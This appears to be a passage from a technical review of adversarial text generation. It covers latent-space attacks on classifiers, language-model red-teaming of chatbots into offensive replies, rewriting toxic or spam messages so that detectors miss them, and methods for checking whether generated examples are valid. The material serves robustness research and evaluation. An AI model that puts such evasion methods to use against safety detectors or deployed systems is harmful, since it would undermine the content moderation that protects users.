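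Hybrid shrinking search starts with a wide range of distances and narrows it. Suppose, for illustration, that the range is 0 to 1 and the closest success is at 0.6. The search then samples between 0 and 0.6. If nothing succeeds, it raises the lower limit to the midpoint, 0.3, and samples again. If it then finds a success at 0.4, that becomes the new upper limit and the lower limit returns to 0. Once the limits are less than 0.01 apart, the search moves inwards from its best result in bands of 0.01, and stops after a set number of consecutive bands without a success. Zhao and colleagues found it about four times as fast, with similar results.

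Both methods give only an upper bound on the true minimum distance. A hundred random directions cover very little of a 100-dimensional space, so the search can easily miss a closer example. If the classifier's mistakes occupy only a thin region, the search will tend to miss them and overstate the distance more than it would for a classifier with widespread mistakes.

OpenAttack, an open-source toolkit, implements the attack rather differently. For SNLI, it draws 10 samples per round and changes each entry of the latent vector by up to 0.05 at first, doubling this limit after every failed round. In 100 dimensions, even the first-round changes have a typical length of about 0.29, so it hardly ever tests shorter distances. The toolkit's default version, for another dataset, passes the sentence through the autoencoder once, with noise, and returns the output if the prediction has changed, without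 searching the latent space. Success rates from this toolkit are therefore weak evidence about the original method.

### Latent distance and accuracy

The main experiment on text uses textual entailment. A classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The attack rewrites only the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues ran the faster search on 1,260 test sentences against three classifiers. The simplest averages each sentence's word vectors, the second is an LSTM, and the third is a TreeLSTM, which also uses the sentences' grammatical structure.

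| Classifier | Test accuracy | Average latent distance | How often its distance was the largest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

The more accurate classifiers needed larger moves, and Zhao and colleagues propose using latent distance to evaluate classifiers without labelled data. Across 80 classifiers of handwritten digits, accuracy and average distance correlate strongly. The evidence for text is much weaker because it comes from only three classifiers, which would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, although the difference between TreeLSTM and the other two is statistically significant across sentences.

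A pilot study then asked people about 20 sentence pairs, with four responses to each question. When the target was the LSTM, they judged 86% of the rewritten hypotheses grammatical and 81% similar to the original. For the TreeLSTM, the figures were 78% and 58%. If every pair got four responses, each percentage comes from 80 answers about only 20 items, so it could easily be off by ten points or more.

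Zhao and colleagues take the lower similarity as further evidence that fooling a better classifier takes a bigger change. But the better classifier could also have changed its answer because the meaning had changed. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask people for the correct label of each new pair, but they asked only about grammar and similarity.

### Does the label survive?

The published examples include genuine mistakes by the classifier. In one, the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog" contradicts the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling". When the attack changed the hypothesis to "The person is walking a dog", the LSTM wrongly switched its prediction to entailment.

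Against TreeLSTM, the attack produced "A man is winning a race", and the prediction changed to neutral. This is probably a mistake too, since a man at a grill is not winning a race. But the new hypothesis has almost nothing to do with the old one, and the correct label stayed the same only because most unrelated activities contradict the premise.

In another case the correct label does change. The premise is "The man walks among the large trees", and the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods" is neutral. TreeLSTM's prediction changed to contradiction when the hypothesis became "The man is lost in a bed". A man in a bed is not walking among trees, so the new prediction is correct and the sentence is not adversarial under either $A_p$ or $A_u$.

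According to the printed table, the simplest classifier wrongly labeled the original pair in the same example a contradiction, then correctly labeled "The man is lost at the woods" neutral. This still satisfies the definition, which only requires the prediction to change.

These cases weaken the argument for using latent distance to measure robustness. A perfect classifier would change its prediction only when the correct label changed, but the search would still return the nearest sentence it could find with a different correct label and count it as an "adversarial example". The distance to that sentence would depend on the original sentence and the generator, and would reveal no weakness in the classifier. Some of TreeLSTM's lead in the table may come from such cases, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how many there were.

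Their experiments with Google Translate avoid the problem by comparing each new sentence with its own translation. They searched for English sentences with two verbs whose German translations had only one. Starting from "Elderly people walking down a city street", the search reached "A man walking down a street playing", whose German translation included only the playing. The two English sentences differ in meaning, but a missing verb is a translation error regardless of what the original sentence meant. The outputs of sentiment and entailment classifiers can't be checked against their inputs in this way.

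### What the distance measures

The distances in the table are very small for this space. A random Gaussian vector with 100 entries has a length of about 10, and two such vectors are typically about 14 apart. TreeLSTM's average of 0.26 is less than 2% of that distance. If a move this short can change woods to a bed, a small distance doesn't guarantee a small change in meaning.

The guarantee would require a smooth decoder, one that produces similar sentences from nearby vectors. In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) explain why training doesn't necessarily produce one. They analyse an autoencoder whose latent vectors must follow a Gaussian distribution. If the networks are powerful enough, any one-to-one assignment of sentences to vectors, even a random one, can reach the same best reconstruction score. The loss therefore doesn't favour placing "the food was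 good" next to "the food was great".

Shen and colleagues also tested several autoencoders on restaurant reviews. For each sentence, they found the ten others that differed from it by the fewest word edits, relative to length, and checked how many were also among its neighbours in the latent space. For ARAE, the model type behind the attack, fewer than 1% of these sentences were. Shifting an ARAE vector in a direction meant to change the tense turned a sentence about an unexpected charge into "amazing egg of the may i actually!"

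Zhao and colleagues' version may do better, because word edits are a poor measure of meaning and their version has a different encoder, different training data and an inverter. As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose deleting random words from the input and training the model to restore the full sentence. Sentences that share most of their words then tend to be close together. In their tests, the model trained this way found 1.5 to 2 times as many of the true neighbours as the same autoencoder trained without the deletions.

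Even with a well-organised latent space, the decoder produces discrete text, so the output stays the same while the vector moves within one region and changes to another sentence at the region's edge. The measured distance therefore depends on where these changes occur as well as on the classifier. Comparing two classifiers with the same decoder and sentences removes part of this problem, so the ranking in the table is more trustworthy than the distances themselves. Distances from different generators are not comparable.

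The search can also start from the wrong sentence. If $G(I(x))$ is not the original sentence, the prediction may change before the vector has moved. Zhao and colleagues report that adjusting the inverter's output for each input can improve the results.

Recent autoencoders have largely solved the problem of exact reconstruction. Those in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) reproduced up to 97.4% of documents word for word, at lengths of up to 1,024 tokens. But by Shen and colleagues' argument, exact reconstruction does not ensure that neighbouring vectors have similar meanings, and some encoders place even opposite meanings close together.

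### Using gradients and rewards

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can use gradients instead of random sampling. *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* (Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad, 2019) trains a VAE with two encoders. The first maps the input to a latent vector, and the second learns to output a slightly shifted version of that vector, which the decoder turns into an adversarial text. The training loss includes the attack term only while the output stays within a set distance of the input. After training, the second encoder supplies the shift directly, so the attack doesn't need a separate search for each sentence.

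For entailment, Dia and colleagues also restore the missing condition on the label, counting a new hypothesis as adversarial only if a person finds that the correct label has stayed the same. They list outputs that their method had wrongly treated as successes. With the premise "A skier", for example, the hypothesis "Someone is skiing" became "Man is skiing", and the classifier correctly moved from entailment to neutral, because the skier could be a woman.

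In a pilot study by Dia and colleagues, people judged 83.7% of the new hypotheses to be sound and 60.4% to be similar to the originals. For 20 examples from the method of Zhao and colleagues, the figures were 79.6% and 56.3%, close to the earlier ratings for TreeLSTM. With 20 examples per method, a difference of four percentage points is too small to establish that gradients preserve meaning better than random search. Dia and colleagues note that small changes to a latent vector may disappear in decoding, while large ones can produce nonsense.

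*On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas, 2024) describes a simpler attack on a classifier that sorts news items into four topics. The attack encodes an item, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss and shifts every entry of the latent vector by 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss. Success rates varied by topic. After the attack, the classifier labelled 27.7% of sports items as world news, but only 2.4% of world news items as sport.

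These rates are hard to interpret because the autoencoder loses most of the content before any attack. It reconstructed a report on American cyclists winning medals in Athens as a report on cricket between India and Australia. Sooksatra and colleagues accept this because the topic is still sport. They count a success when the classifier assigns the original topic to the reconstruction and a different topic to the shifted version, and no person checks either text. One of their successes is an item about Google's share price whose label changed from business to science and technology, where some readers might have put it anyway.

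Gradient attacks can also work on models whose weights are secret. *Natural Adversarial Sentence Generation with Gradient-based Perturbation* (2019) describes shifting the sentence vectors that a sentiment classifier uses and training a decoder to write text from them. It reports a 20% relative drop in average accuracy on a public sentiment service. The drop reflects real errors only to the extent that the new sentences kept their original sentiment.

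*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) returns to the black-box setting with a stronger autoencoder, SONAR. It attacks models that take a picture and a written query and mark the object the query describes. The attack samples vectors around the query's latent vector, decodes them and uses reinforcement learning to move towards those that make the model mark the object less accurately. A penalty grows with the squared distance from the starting vector.

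Even with the penalty, a separate check on meaning is needed. Zinkovich and colleagues filter the results with a language model, a minimum similarity between sentence vectors and rules on punctuation. Against one target, 42.4% of queries had a paraphrase that passed the filter and cut accuracy by at least 10%, compared with 25.1% when a language model paraphrased each query once. But on 310 pairs they labelled by hand, only 67% of the paraphrases that passed the filter were valid, so the true rates are probably lower. They also found that one of SONAR's 768 numbers almost entirely tracks sentence length (a correlation of −0.956), so a shorter paraphrase can look distant even if it means the same thing.

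### What the source text still provides

As in generation from scratch, the decoder writes the whole sentence, so it can change the subject, verb and setting at once. The fluency of the result depends on the generator. A person still has to read the new sentence to determine its correct label.

The source text makes the label easier to check, because the reader only has to decide whether the change affects it. It also ties each search to one real sentence, but it provides a starting point for measuring distance, the vector $I(x)$, which a text generated from scratch lacks.

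## Using large language models to write adversarial test inputs

An instruction-following language model can write "a sarcastic negative review of a costume drama" on request, so a tester no longer has to train a generator as Ren and colleagues did. The instruction sets the class, the topic and the style, and random sampling makes each text different. The tester runs every text through the target and keeps the ones it gets wrong. This is a black-box attack, so it also works on a commercial service whose weights are secret.

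When the target is a classifier, the filter also keeps the language model's own mistakes, because it selects every text whose predicted label differs from the intended one. Suppose a tester requests 1,000 negative reviews, the language model writes 950 negative and 50 positive ones, and the classifier labels 98% of each kind correctly. The filter keeps the 19 negative reviews that the classifier wrongly labels positive and the 49 positive reviews that it correctly labels positive. So 49 of the 68 texts kept, or 72%, are not adversarial, even though the language model followed its instructions 95% of the time.

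### Testing a chatbot with generated questions

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work. Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a system misbehave, which people had mostly done themselves. The researchers tested a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and used Gopher to write the test questions too. A smaller Gopher model, fine-tuned on labelled dialogues, estimated the probability $r$ that a reply was offensive.

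In the simplest variant, Perez and colleagues had Gopher continue a list headed "List of questions to ask someone" and sampled 500,000 different questions. The classifier labeled 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

The second variant puts earlier questions into the prompt as examples. Each prompt contains five, and a question's chance of selection is proportional to $e^{r/T}$, with $T$ set to 0.1. A question whose reply had an $r$ of 0.9 is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with an $r$ of 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the earlier ones and were about as varied. Perez and colleagues also fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had succeeded. The fine-tuned model's questions drew offensive replies about as often as those produced by prompting with examples, but they were less varied.

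The last variant uses reinforcement learning. The generator writes questions, and training adjusts its weights to make high-reward questions more likely. The reward is $-\log(1-r)$, which is 0.11 when $r$ is 0.1 and 2.30 when $r$ is 0.9. A KL penalty limits how far the generator moves from the fine-tuned model it started as. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

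A stronger penalty made the generated questions more varied but somewhat less successful. They were then about as effective and varied as questions that paid workers had written to provoke a chatbot. But 36% of the workers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the generated ones, so people and models probably expose different failures.

These counts depend on the classifier that judges the replies. Perez and colleagues warn that such classifiers are often inaccurate, and that people or other classifiers should check the replies that a flawed one flags. Some failures can be identified without a classifier. A simple text search can establish that 1,709 of the replies to the same 500,000 questions repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data.

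The questions needed hardly any checking. Perez and colleagues accepted any that contained a question mark, because an offensive reply is a failure whatever the question was. A sentiment classifier's answer can be judged only against the correct label, so using the method on classifiers requires an extra step to establish that label.

### Why the generators repeat themselves

The "invisible" questions illustrate a general problem with reinforcement learning. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trace this problem to the reward, which depends only on success. Once the generator has found a few questions that work, writing them more often raises its average reward, since each copy gets the same reward as the first. A stronger KL penalty preserves variety, but it also keeps the generator close to a starting model that may be bad at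 the task.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of diversity using the average distance between the feature vectors of texts that the generator writes for the same task. After 24 updates with a success-only reward, this distance had fallen to between 61% and 63% of the untrained model's in three runs, while the success rate had risen. In two of the runs, the distance first rose well above its starting value, so a shorter experiment might have missed the fall. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that successful texts from plain prompting were slightly more varied than those from its best trained generators.

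### Rewarding distance from earlier outputs

Hong and colleagues add a reward for novelty. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all test cases that the generator has written so far, and let $\phi(x)$ be the feature vector of a new one. The novelty reward is

$$B_{\cos}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}.$$

Each term is a cosine similarity, so the reward is higher when a text is less similar to earlier texts. A second reward is higher when the text shares fewer word sequences with them, and a third term encourages more random word choice.

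In one experiment, the generator added a few words to the beginning of an IMDB review, and the target, the small language model GPT-2, continued the text. A classifier judged whether the continuation was toxic. The generator with novelty rewards succeeded about as often as one trained on success alone, and its texts were more varied. Some of the difference in variety is due to the experiment's design, because Hong and colleagues measured variety by word overlap and the distance between feature vectors, which are much the same measures that the novelty rewards used.

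Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiveR-CT* that a sum or average of similarity over all earlier texts loses its effect as the history grows. Suppose the history holds 1,000 texts and a new text has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. If the generator writes the same text again, its average similarity to the history, which now includes the first copy, is only 0.201, so the repeat earns almost as much reward as the original.

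Zhao, Xu and colleagues fix this by averaging similarity over only the $k$ nearest earlier texts. With $k$ set to 1, the similarity in the example jumps from 0.2 to 1 as soon as the generator repeats itself. They also require only that the generator's success score stay above a threshold on average, instead of rewarding ever higher scores, which leaves it freer to look for new texts.

Other studies change which earlier texts a new text is compared with. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses only earlier successes. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the baseline version of Hong and colleagues' method uses only texts from the last ten batches. This limit keeps the comparison sensitive, but it allows the generator to return to texts it wrote long ago. *PIPETTE* (2026) keeps a record of earlier strategies to prevent such cycling.

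Distance between feature vectors can also overstate how different two tests are. According to *PIPETTE*, generators can satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) likewise argues that texts can be far apart in the feature space without differing in style or in the kind of risk they test.

The variety of test cases can also be measured by what the target does. *SIRAJ* (2025) tests agents, which are language models that can use software tools, and counts the different sequences of tool calls that its test cases produce. Showing the generator its earlier test cases raised the average number of different sequences from 18.3 to 28.4, without a novelty reward.

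None of these distances measures validity. A new text earns a higher reward the more it differs from the generator's own earlier outputs, which may themselves be invalid. A string of random words would score well because it resembles no earlier review, even though a clear and correctly labelled review would score badly if the generator had already written a similar one. Both Hong and colleagues and Zhao, Xu and colleagues therefore include a separate check for gibberish, but a fluent positive review passes that check even if the instruction asked for a negative one.

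Using outside examples does not change this if the method still rewards distance from them. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures novelty against hand-picked prompts and public benchmarks. Its method still needs experts to read a sample of the results and estimate how many reported failures are false.

### Recent tests of classifiers

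No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine three steps: having a language model write texts from scratch, selecting those that an ordinary sentiment or topic classifier misclassifies, and having people confirm the labels. *Detection Avoidance Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a generator against a text classifier, but that classifier detects machine-written text, so the correct label of every output is known in advance. Other recent studies carry out some of these steps.

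*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write tests for hate-speech detectors in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The tests include difficult types, such as negated insults and posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. For each combination of test type and social group, the model received three to five examples that native speakers had checked and wrote ten new ones. This produced 19,802 texts.

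Three native speakers per language then read a sample of 100 texts. A text passed if all three agreed on the intended label, it sounded natural and made sense without context, and it matched the requested group and test type. On average 72% passed, ranging from 61% in Tagalog to 80% in Vietnamese. The texts did worst at matching the test type. The language model was much better at producing the requested label than the requested kind of difficulty. The Indonesian texts scored 0.83 out of 1 for carrying the intended label, but only 0.47 for matching the requested test type.

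*HateBench* (2025) tested hate-speech detectors on 11,016 model-written texts, all of which the researchers read and labelled themselves instead of relying on the intended labels. Neither study selected texts because a detector had misclassified them, so both measure how detectors perform on model-written text in general, whereas an attacker would look for texts on which they fail.

Selection by error does occur in work on over-refusal. A chatbot that refuses a harmless request has in effect classified it as harmful, so the request fits the definition of $A_u$. In *FalseReject* (2025), one language model writes requests meant to look dangerous but be harmless, and a second model checks whether they are harmless. *SSP-Bench* (2026) also gives its generator source material, using Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics and harmless questions from existing benchmarks.

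*OVERT* (2025) also filters its prompts, which ask an image generator for harmless pictures and are in some cases converted from other text. A language model removes any harmful ones, and people check 100 per category. The final set keeps only prompts that one model, Chameleon-7B, refuses more often than a set threshold. As *OVERT* acknowledges, this favours the kinds of prompt that Chameleon-7B tends to refuse. Chameleon-7B's refusal rate on the final set is therefore high by construction and can't be compared fairly with that of other models.

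### Wrongly scored answers

The closest recent counterpart to Ren and colleagues' attack targets reward models. Developers train chatbots using reward models, which score the chatbots' answers. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) look for answers that clearly belong to one class, such as harmless answers, but receive a score that fits the other class.

To find good answers that the reward model scores low, the search starts with a language model trained to write good answers. At each step, it takes the language model's most probable next tokens and chooses the one that gives the unfinished answer the lowest score. The choice also depends on a second term, which is meant to keep the text fluent. The printed formula for this case gives that term the wrong sign, since minimising it would favour improbable tokens. The finished answer counts as a failure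 of the reward model if it scores below an answer to the same request that people had rejected.

This method needs no discriminator because the language model that writes the answers is supposed to ensure that they belong to the intended class. It can still fail, because the search always selects the lowest-scoring option, and a low score is sometimes deserved. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check the class of the answers, and they leave human annotation to later users because of its cost. Their search found failures more effectively than random edits or prompts that named particular attributes when the answers were good, but it had no clear advantage when they were bad.

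They then added the failures to the reward model's training data and retrained it. The model became more robust on average to misspellings, repeated phrases and similar changes, and kept its accuracy on ordinary answers. This result is better evidence about robustness than Ren and colleagues' test, because a different language model had made these changes, whereas Ren and colleagues reused the generator that had supplied the training texts.

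### Questions written to be difficult

Researchers who train reasoning models also have language models write test questions from scratch. In *R-Zero* (2025), one model writes questions and a second, the solver, tries to answer them, without any existing questions or human labels to start from. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which adopts the same reward, gives the formula. Let $p$ be the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer. The question writer receives

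$$r_{\text{unc}} = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The reward is 1 if half of the answers agree and 0.2 if nine out of ten agree. The formula uses disagreement because the questions come without correct answers to measure error against. To discourage repetition, questions that share many word sequences are grouped, and a question whose group makes up a quarter of the batch loses 0.25.

A question that makes no sense can also divide the solver's answers evenly and earn the full reward. *RISE* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, warns of "pseudo-difficult but meaningless questions" and adds a supervisor to reject them. But the supervisor has the same weights as the solver, so it may accept a bad question for the same reason the solver tried to answer it.

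Two other methods use real text. *D²Evo* (2026) gives the question writer real questions of medium difficulty as references, to keep it from drifting towards trivial or unsolvable ones. In *SPICE* (2025), the question writer works from a real document that the solver does not see, and takes the correct answer from it. *SPICE* can therefore reward questions that the solver gets right about half the time, which is better evidence of difficulty than disagreement.

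### Rewriting a given text

Language models can also carry out perturbation-based attacks. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) starts from messages that the target has correctly identified as spam, hateful, toxic or false. One model explains the target's decision, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the message, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the target's answer stays the same or the similarity is too low, the models try again, for up to eight rounds.

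With GPT-4o as the target, 47% to 97% of the messages across the five datasets had a rewrite that changed the answer and passed the similarity check. A simpler version, in which one model does both the planning and the rewriting, succeeded on 25% to 92% and cost about 1.5 cents per message, compared with 7 cents for the full version.

How much the source text helps here depends on the similarity checker. Llama-3-70B gave high scores to many rewrites from the simpler version that were much shorter than the source and contained only fragments of it. Sultana and colleagues recommend using GPT-4o instead. Even an accurate similarity score would not determine the rewrite's label, since removing a single insult can make a hateful comment harmless.

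## Why a text without a source has to be compared with real examples

Unlike a rewritten message, a text generated from scratch has no original to compare it with, so checking it requires a substitute. In *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) propose using the real texts closest to the generated text in a feature space.

### What a source text supplies

A source matters most because it supplies a label. Song and colleagues note that earlier work on images assumed that an altered image had the same correct label as the labelled image it was close to. This assumption is safe in some fields. Henderson and colleagues give the example of malware, which remains malware however well an attacker disguises it. But a review's label depends on the words that the attack changes, so the new version has only a presumed label, which someone can overturn by reading it.

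A source also provides a starting point for measuring change. An example in TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to an open-source library of attacks, uses 200 film reviews. The classifier got 43 of them wrong before any attack, so the library skipped those and attacked the other 157. It changed the classifier's answer on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. Because the classifier had been right about all 157 before the attack, the edits must have caused those 128 errors.

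Henderson and colleagues also measure how large the change is. Their adversarial gain is the distance between the model's two outputs divided by the distance between the two inputs. One review calls a film "as lively and as fun as it is unapologetically dumb". Replacing "dumb" with "ineffective" moved the text by 0.13 and the classifier's output by 0.64, a gain of nearly 5. Such a large response to a small edit suggests a mistake. The gain can't be calculated for a text with no source, because there is no original input or output to compare it with.

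Finally, a source is evidence that such inputs occur, since somebody wrote it. This evidence is weaker for the edited version. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people real reviews and reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. The participants thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial reviews, but also 21.4% of the real ones. Text generated from scratch has no source to provide this evidence, so it may be something that no reviewer would write.

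When a text is generated from scratch, real texts near it can partly replace the missing source. They have labels, an encoder can measure how far the generated text is from them, and they show that people write similar things.

### Generator error and classifier error

When a generator is meant to write a negative review and the target classifier labels the result positive, the classifier may be wrong, or the generator may have failed to write a negative review. The attack records the same pair of labels, negative and positive, in both cases, so deciding which one is wrong requires other evidence.

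The generator and the classifier can also both be wrong. A news item meant to be about sport might read as world news while the classifier labels it business. With two classes, a review meant to be negative might read as positive while the classifier labels it negative. The review then counts as a failed attack in the attack success rate, even though the classifier mislabeled it.

Ren and colleagues' results on Rotten Tomatoes show how much this distinction can change the count of classifier errors. The classifier's output differed from the intended label on 90.2% of the generated texts, and 75% of a hand-checked sample were valid. Assume for now that "valid" means only that people assigned the intended label. At these rates, out of 1,000 texts, the classifier's output would differ from the intended label on 902, and people's labels would differ from it on 250. If all 250 are among the 902,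 the other 652 are genuine classifier errors. But up to 98 of the 250 could be texts on which the classifier's output matched the intended label, which would leave 152 wrongly labeled texts among the 902 and 750 genuine errors.

In general, if $S$ is the attack success rate and $V$ the validity, the share $G$ of texts that are both valid and misclassified satisfies

$$\max(0,\ S + V - 1) \le G \le \min(S, V).$$

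| Dataset | Discriminators | Genuine errors, as a share of all texts | Genuine errors, as a share of apparent successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 65.2% to 75% | 72% to 83% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | no | 9.1% to 15% | 10% to 16% |
| IMDB | yes | 66.9% to 73% | 71% to 78% |
| IMDB | no | 6.3% to 12% | 7% to 13% |

Without discriminators, the success rate on Rotten Tomatoes is about four percentage points higher, but the share of genuine errors is at least 50 points lower. The true figures are probably near the lower end of each range, because most of the mislabelled texts should be among the apparent successes. When the intended label is wrong, a reasonably accurate classifier will usually disagree with it.

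If "validity" is read more strictly, so that the text must also mislead the classifier, the reported 75% and 15% are the shares of genuine errors. Allowing for the small sample widens the first range to between 57% and 83%. Ren and colleagues could have avoided the calculation by having people read only texts to which the classifier gave a label other than the intended one. The share of those texts judged valid would have been the share of successes that were genuine.

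### A vote among the nearest labelled texts

Henderson and colleagues want to use the neighbouring texts as a reference point for computing gain. The neighbours' labels also allow a simpler check, which works like a standard k-nearest-neighbours classifier. It finds the most common label among the $k$ reference texts nearest to the generated text and compares it with the intended label and the target's output. With two classes, an odd $k$ prevents ties.

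Take the invented review from the beginning: "Two hours of gorgeous scenery and a charming cast, and I still wanted my money back." The intended label is negative and the target says positive. Suppose that $k$ is 5 and the search returns these reviews, also invented:

| Cosine similarity | Real review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | "Beautifully shot and well acted, but I left feeling cheated." | negative |
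| 0.81 | "Lovely locations can't save a film this dull." | negative |
| 0.79 | "Gorgeous scenery, charming leads, a perfect evening out." | positive |
| 0.77 | "I want those two hours back." | negative |
| 0.74 | "Pretty to look at, and a waste of a good cast." | negative |

The vote is four to one for negative. It supports the intended label, so the mistake is probably the classifier's. For a review that is meant to be negative, there are four possible outcomes:

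| Target's output | Neighbours' majority | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | The classifier is wrong, and the attack has worked. |
| positive | positive | The generator is wrong, and the text is not adversarial. |
| negative | negative | Nobody is wrong, and the attack has failed. |
| negative | positive | The neighbours are misleading, or the generator and the classifier are both wrong. |

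The last outcome deserves a closer look because it may be a classifier error that the success rate doesn't count. A three-to-two vote is weak evidence for a label, and so is a unanimous vote by distant neighbours. Such texts are best judged by a human reader. With more than two classes, the most common label among the neighbours may also differ from both the generator's label and the target's.

A text the vote confirms is more likely to be genuine when the generator is good. Suppose the vote is right 80% of the time, both for genuine successes and for generator errors. If 750 out of 1,000 apparent successes are genuine, the vote confirms 600 of them and wrongly confirms 50 of the 250 generator errors, so 92% of the confirmed texts are genuine. If only 120 are genuine, as might happen without discriminators, the vote confirms 96 of them along with 176 generator errors. Only 35% of the confirmed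 texts are then genuine, so the vote can't make up for a poor generator.

### Where the neighbours can mislead

The vote is itself a classifier, but there are two reasons to believe it over the target. The attack searched for mistakes by the target, not by the vote. A person can also read the five neighbours and see whether they are relevant, which is much easier than inspecting a network's weights. The first reason is weaker if the encoder resembles the target, because a text that causes a mistake by the target may then also cause one by the vote.

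Neighbours can also share a topic but not a label. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, includes one that changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". Both sentences are about the acting, so an encoder that groups texts by topic may put them close together. If most reviews of costume dramas in a reference set are positive, a negative review of one could lose the neighbours' vote for that reason alone.

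Researchers can find out how often this happens by running the vote on real reviews whose labels they have set aside. If the vote often gets these wrong, it will not be reliable on generated reviews. Researchers can also balance the labels within each topic, or use an encoder trained to separate the labels, in line with Henderson and colleagues' recommendation to learn a feature space for the task. These steps don't fully answer the objection, because an adversarial review is likely to be harder to label than an ordinary one. Its label may well depend on a single phrase, like "I still wanted my money back".

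A good new example may also be far from every known text. One reason to generate from scratch is to reach inputs that no edit of an existing text would produce, and a rule that rejects distant texts would discard them. But garbled text can be far from real reviews too, so comparing a distant text with its neighbours can't show whether it is original or meaningless. Henderson and colleagues still see a use for the method here, because high-gain texts found by comparison with neighbours may reveal regions where more real examples are needed.

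### Human readers, second classifiers and language models

The most direct test is to have people read the generated texts, since the definition of an adversarial text refers to human judgement and the other methods only estimate it. This works very well for simple images. When Song and colleagues tested their panel on real handwritten digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. Sentiment is harder to judge, and in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave unaltered reviews the dataset's label only 88.8% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be due to errors in the dataset, but a panel's verdict on one generated review is clearly still uncertain.

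The main obstacle to having people judge every text is the amount of work. Ren and colleagues generated 50,000 texts for each setting, so five readers per text would have meant 250,000 judgements per setting. Comparing the texts with a reference set reuses judgements that people have already made. The two methods also work well together, since a vote among the nearest real examples can decide the clear cases and people can read the rest.

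A second classifier is easy to run, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) collected toxic comments that attacks had altered to look harmless to three of its own detectors, then tested a filtered set of them on other detectors. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, labelled 77.2% of the comments from one source as harmless, although human readers called about 94% of a sample from the filtered set toxic. Used as a second classifier, Llama Guard would usually have repeated the first detectors' mistake. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, missed only 8.9%, so second classifiers can differ widely.

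Zhu and colleagues built the filtered set by keeping only the comments that two automatic judges both labelled toxic. The first was Mistral-7B, a small language model that was given five worked examples in its prompt and was right 76% of the time. The second was a toxicity classifier that they had trained further on 3,200 comments labelled by people. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments it finds with the share of its "toxic" labels that are correct, was 94%.

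This filtering step raised the toxic share from 88.0% to 94.2%, according to human readers who checked 200 comments before and 200 after it. It also cut the collection from 401,782 comments to 264,672. If the samples are representative, about 104,000 of the 137,000 discarded comments, or roughly three quarters, were toxic and therefore valid examples. The samples are too small for a precise figure, but the filter clearly removed many good examples. It may also have removed the hardest ones, since a comment that is difficult for detectors is likely to be difficult for the judges.

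Larger language models seem to label text more like human readers do. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that replaces words and needs only the target's predicted label, and compares it with four others. On short film reviews, GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the originals but only 61% to 66% of the adversarial versions, depending on the attack. Ten volunteers labelled a separate sample of 50 per attack, with an average accuracy between 63% and 70%. The samples came from attacks with different query limits, so the results can't show whether GPT-4o and the volunteers would agree on the same review.

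If GPT-4o rejects the original label, the result is also ambiguous, because the attack may have changed the text's meaning or may have misled GPT-4o as well as its target. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues attacked a version of GPT-4o directly and changed its answer on 71.7% of the short reviews. Some of the new answers may have been correct, because the attack had replaced about a fifth of the words. Still, a language model is a poor judge of texts that an attacker has optimised against it or a closely related model.

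### How often perturbed texts keep their label

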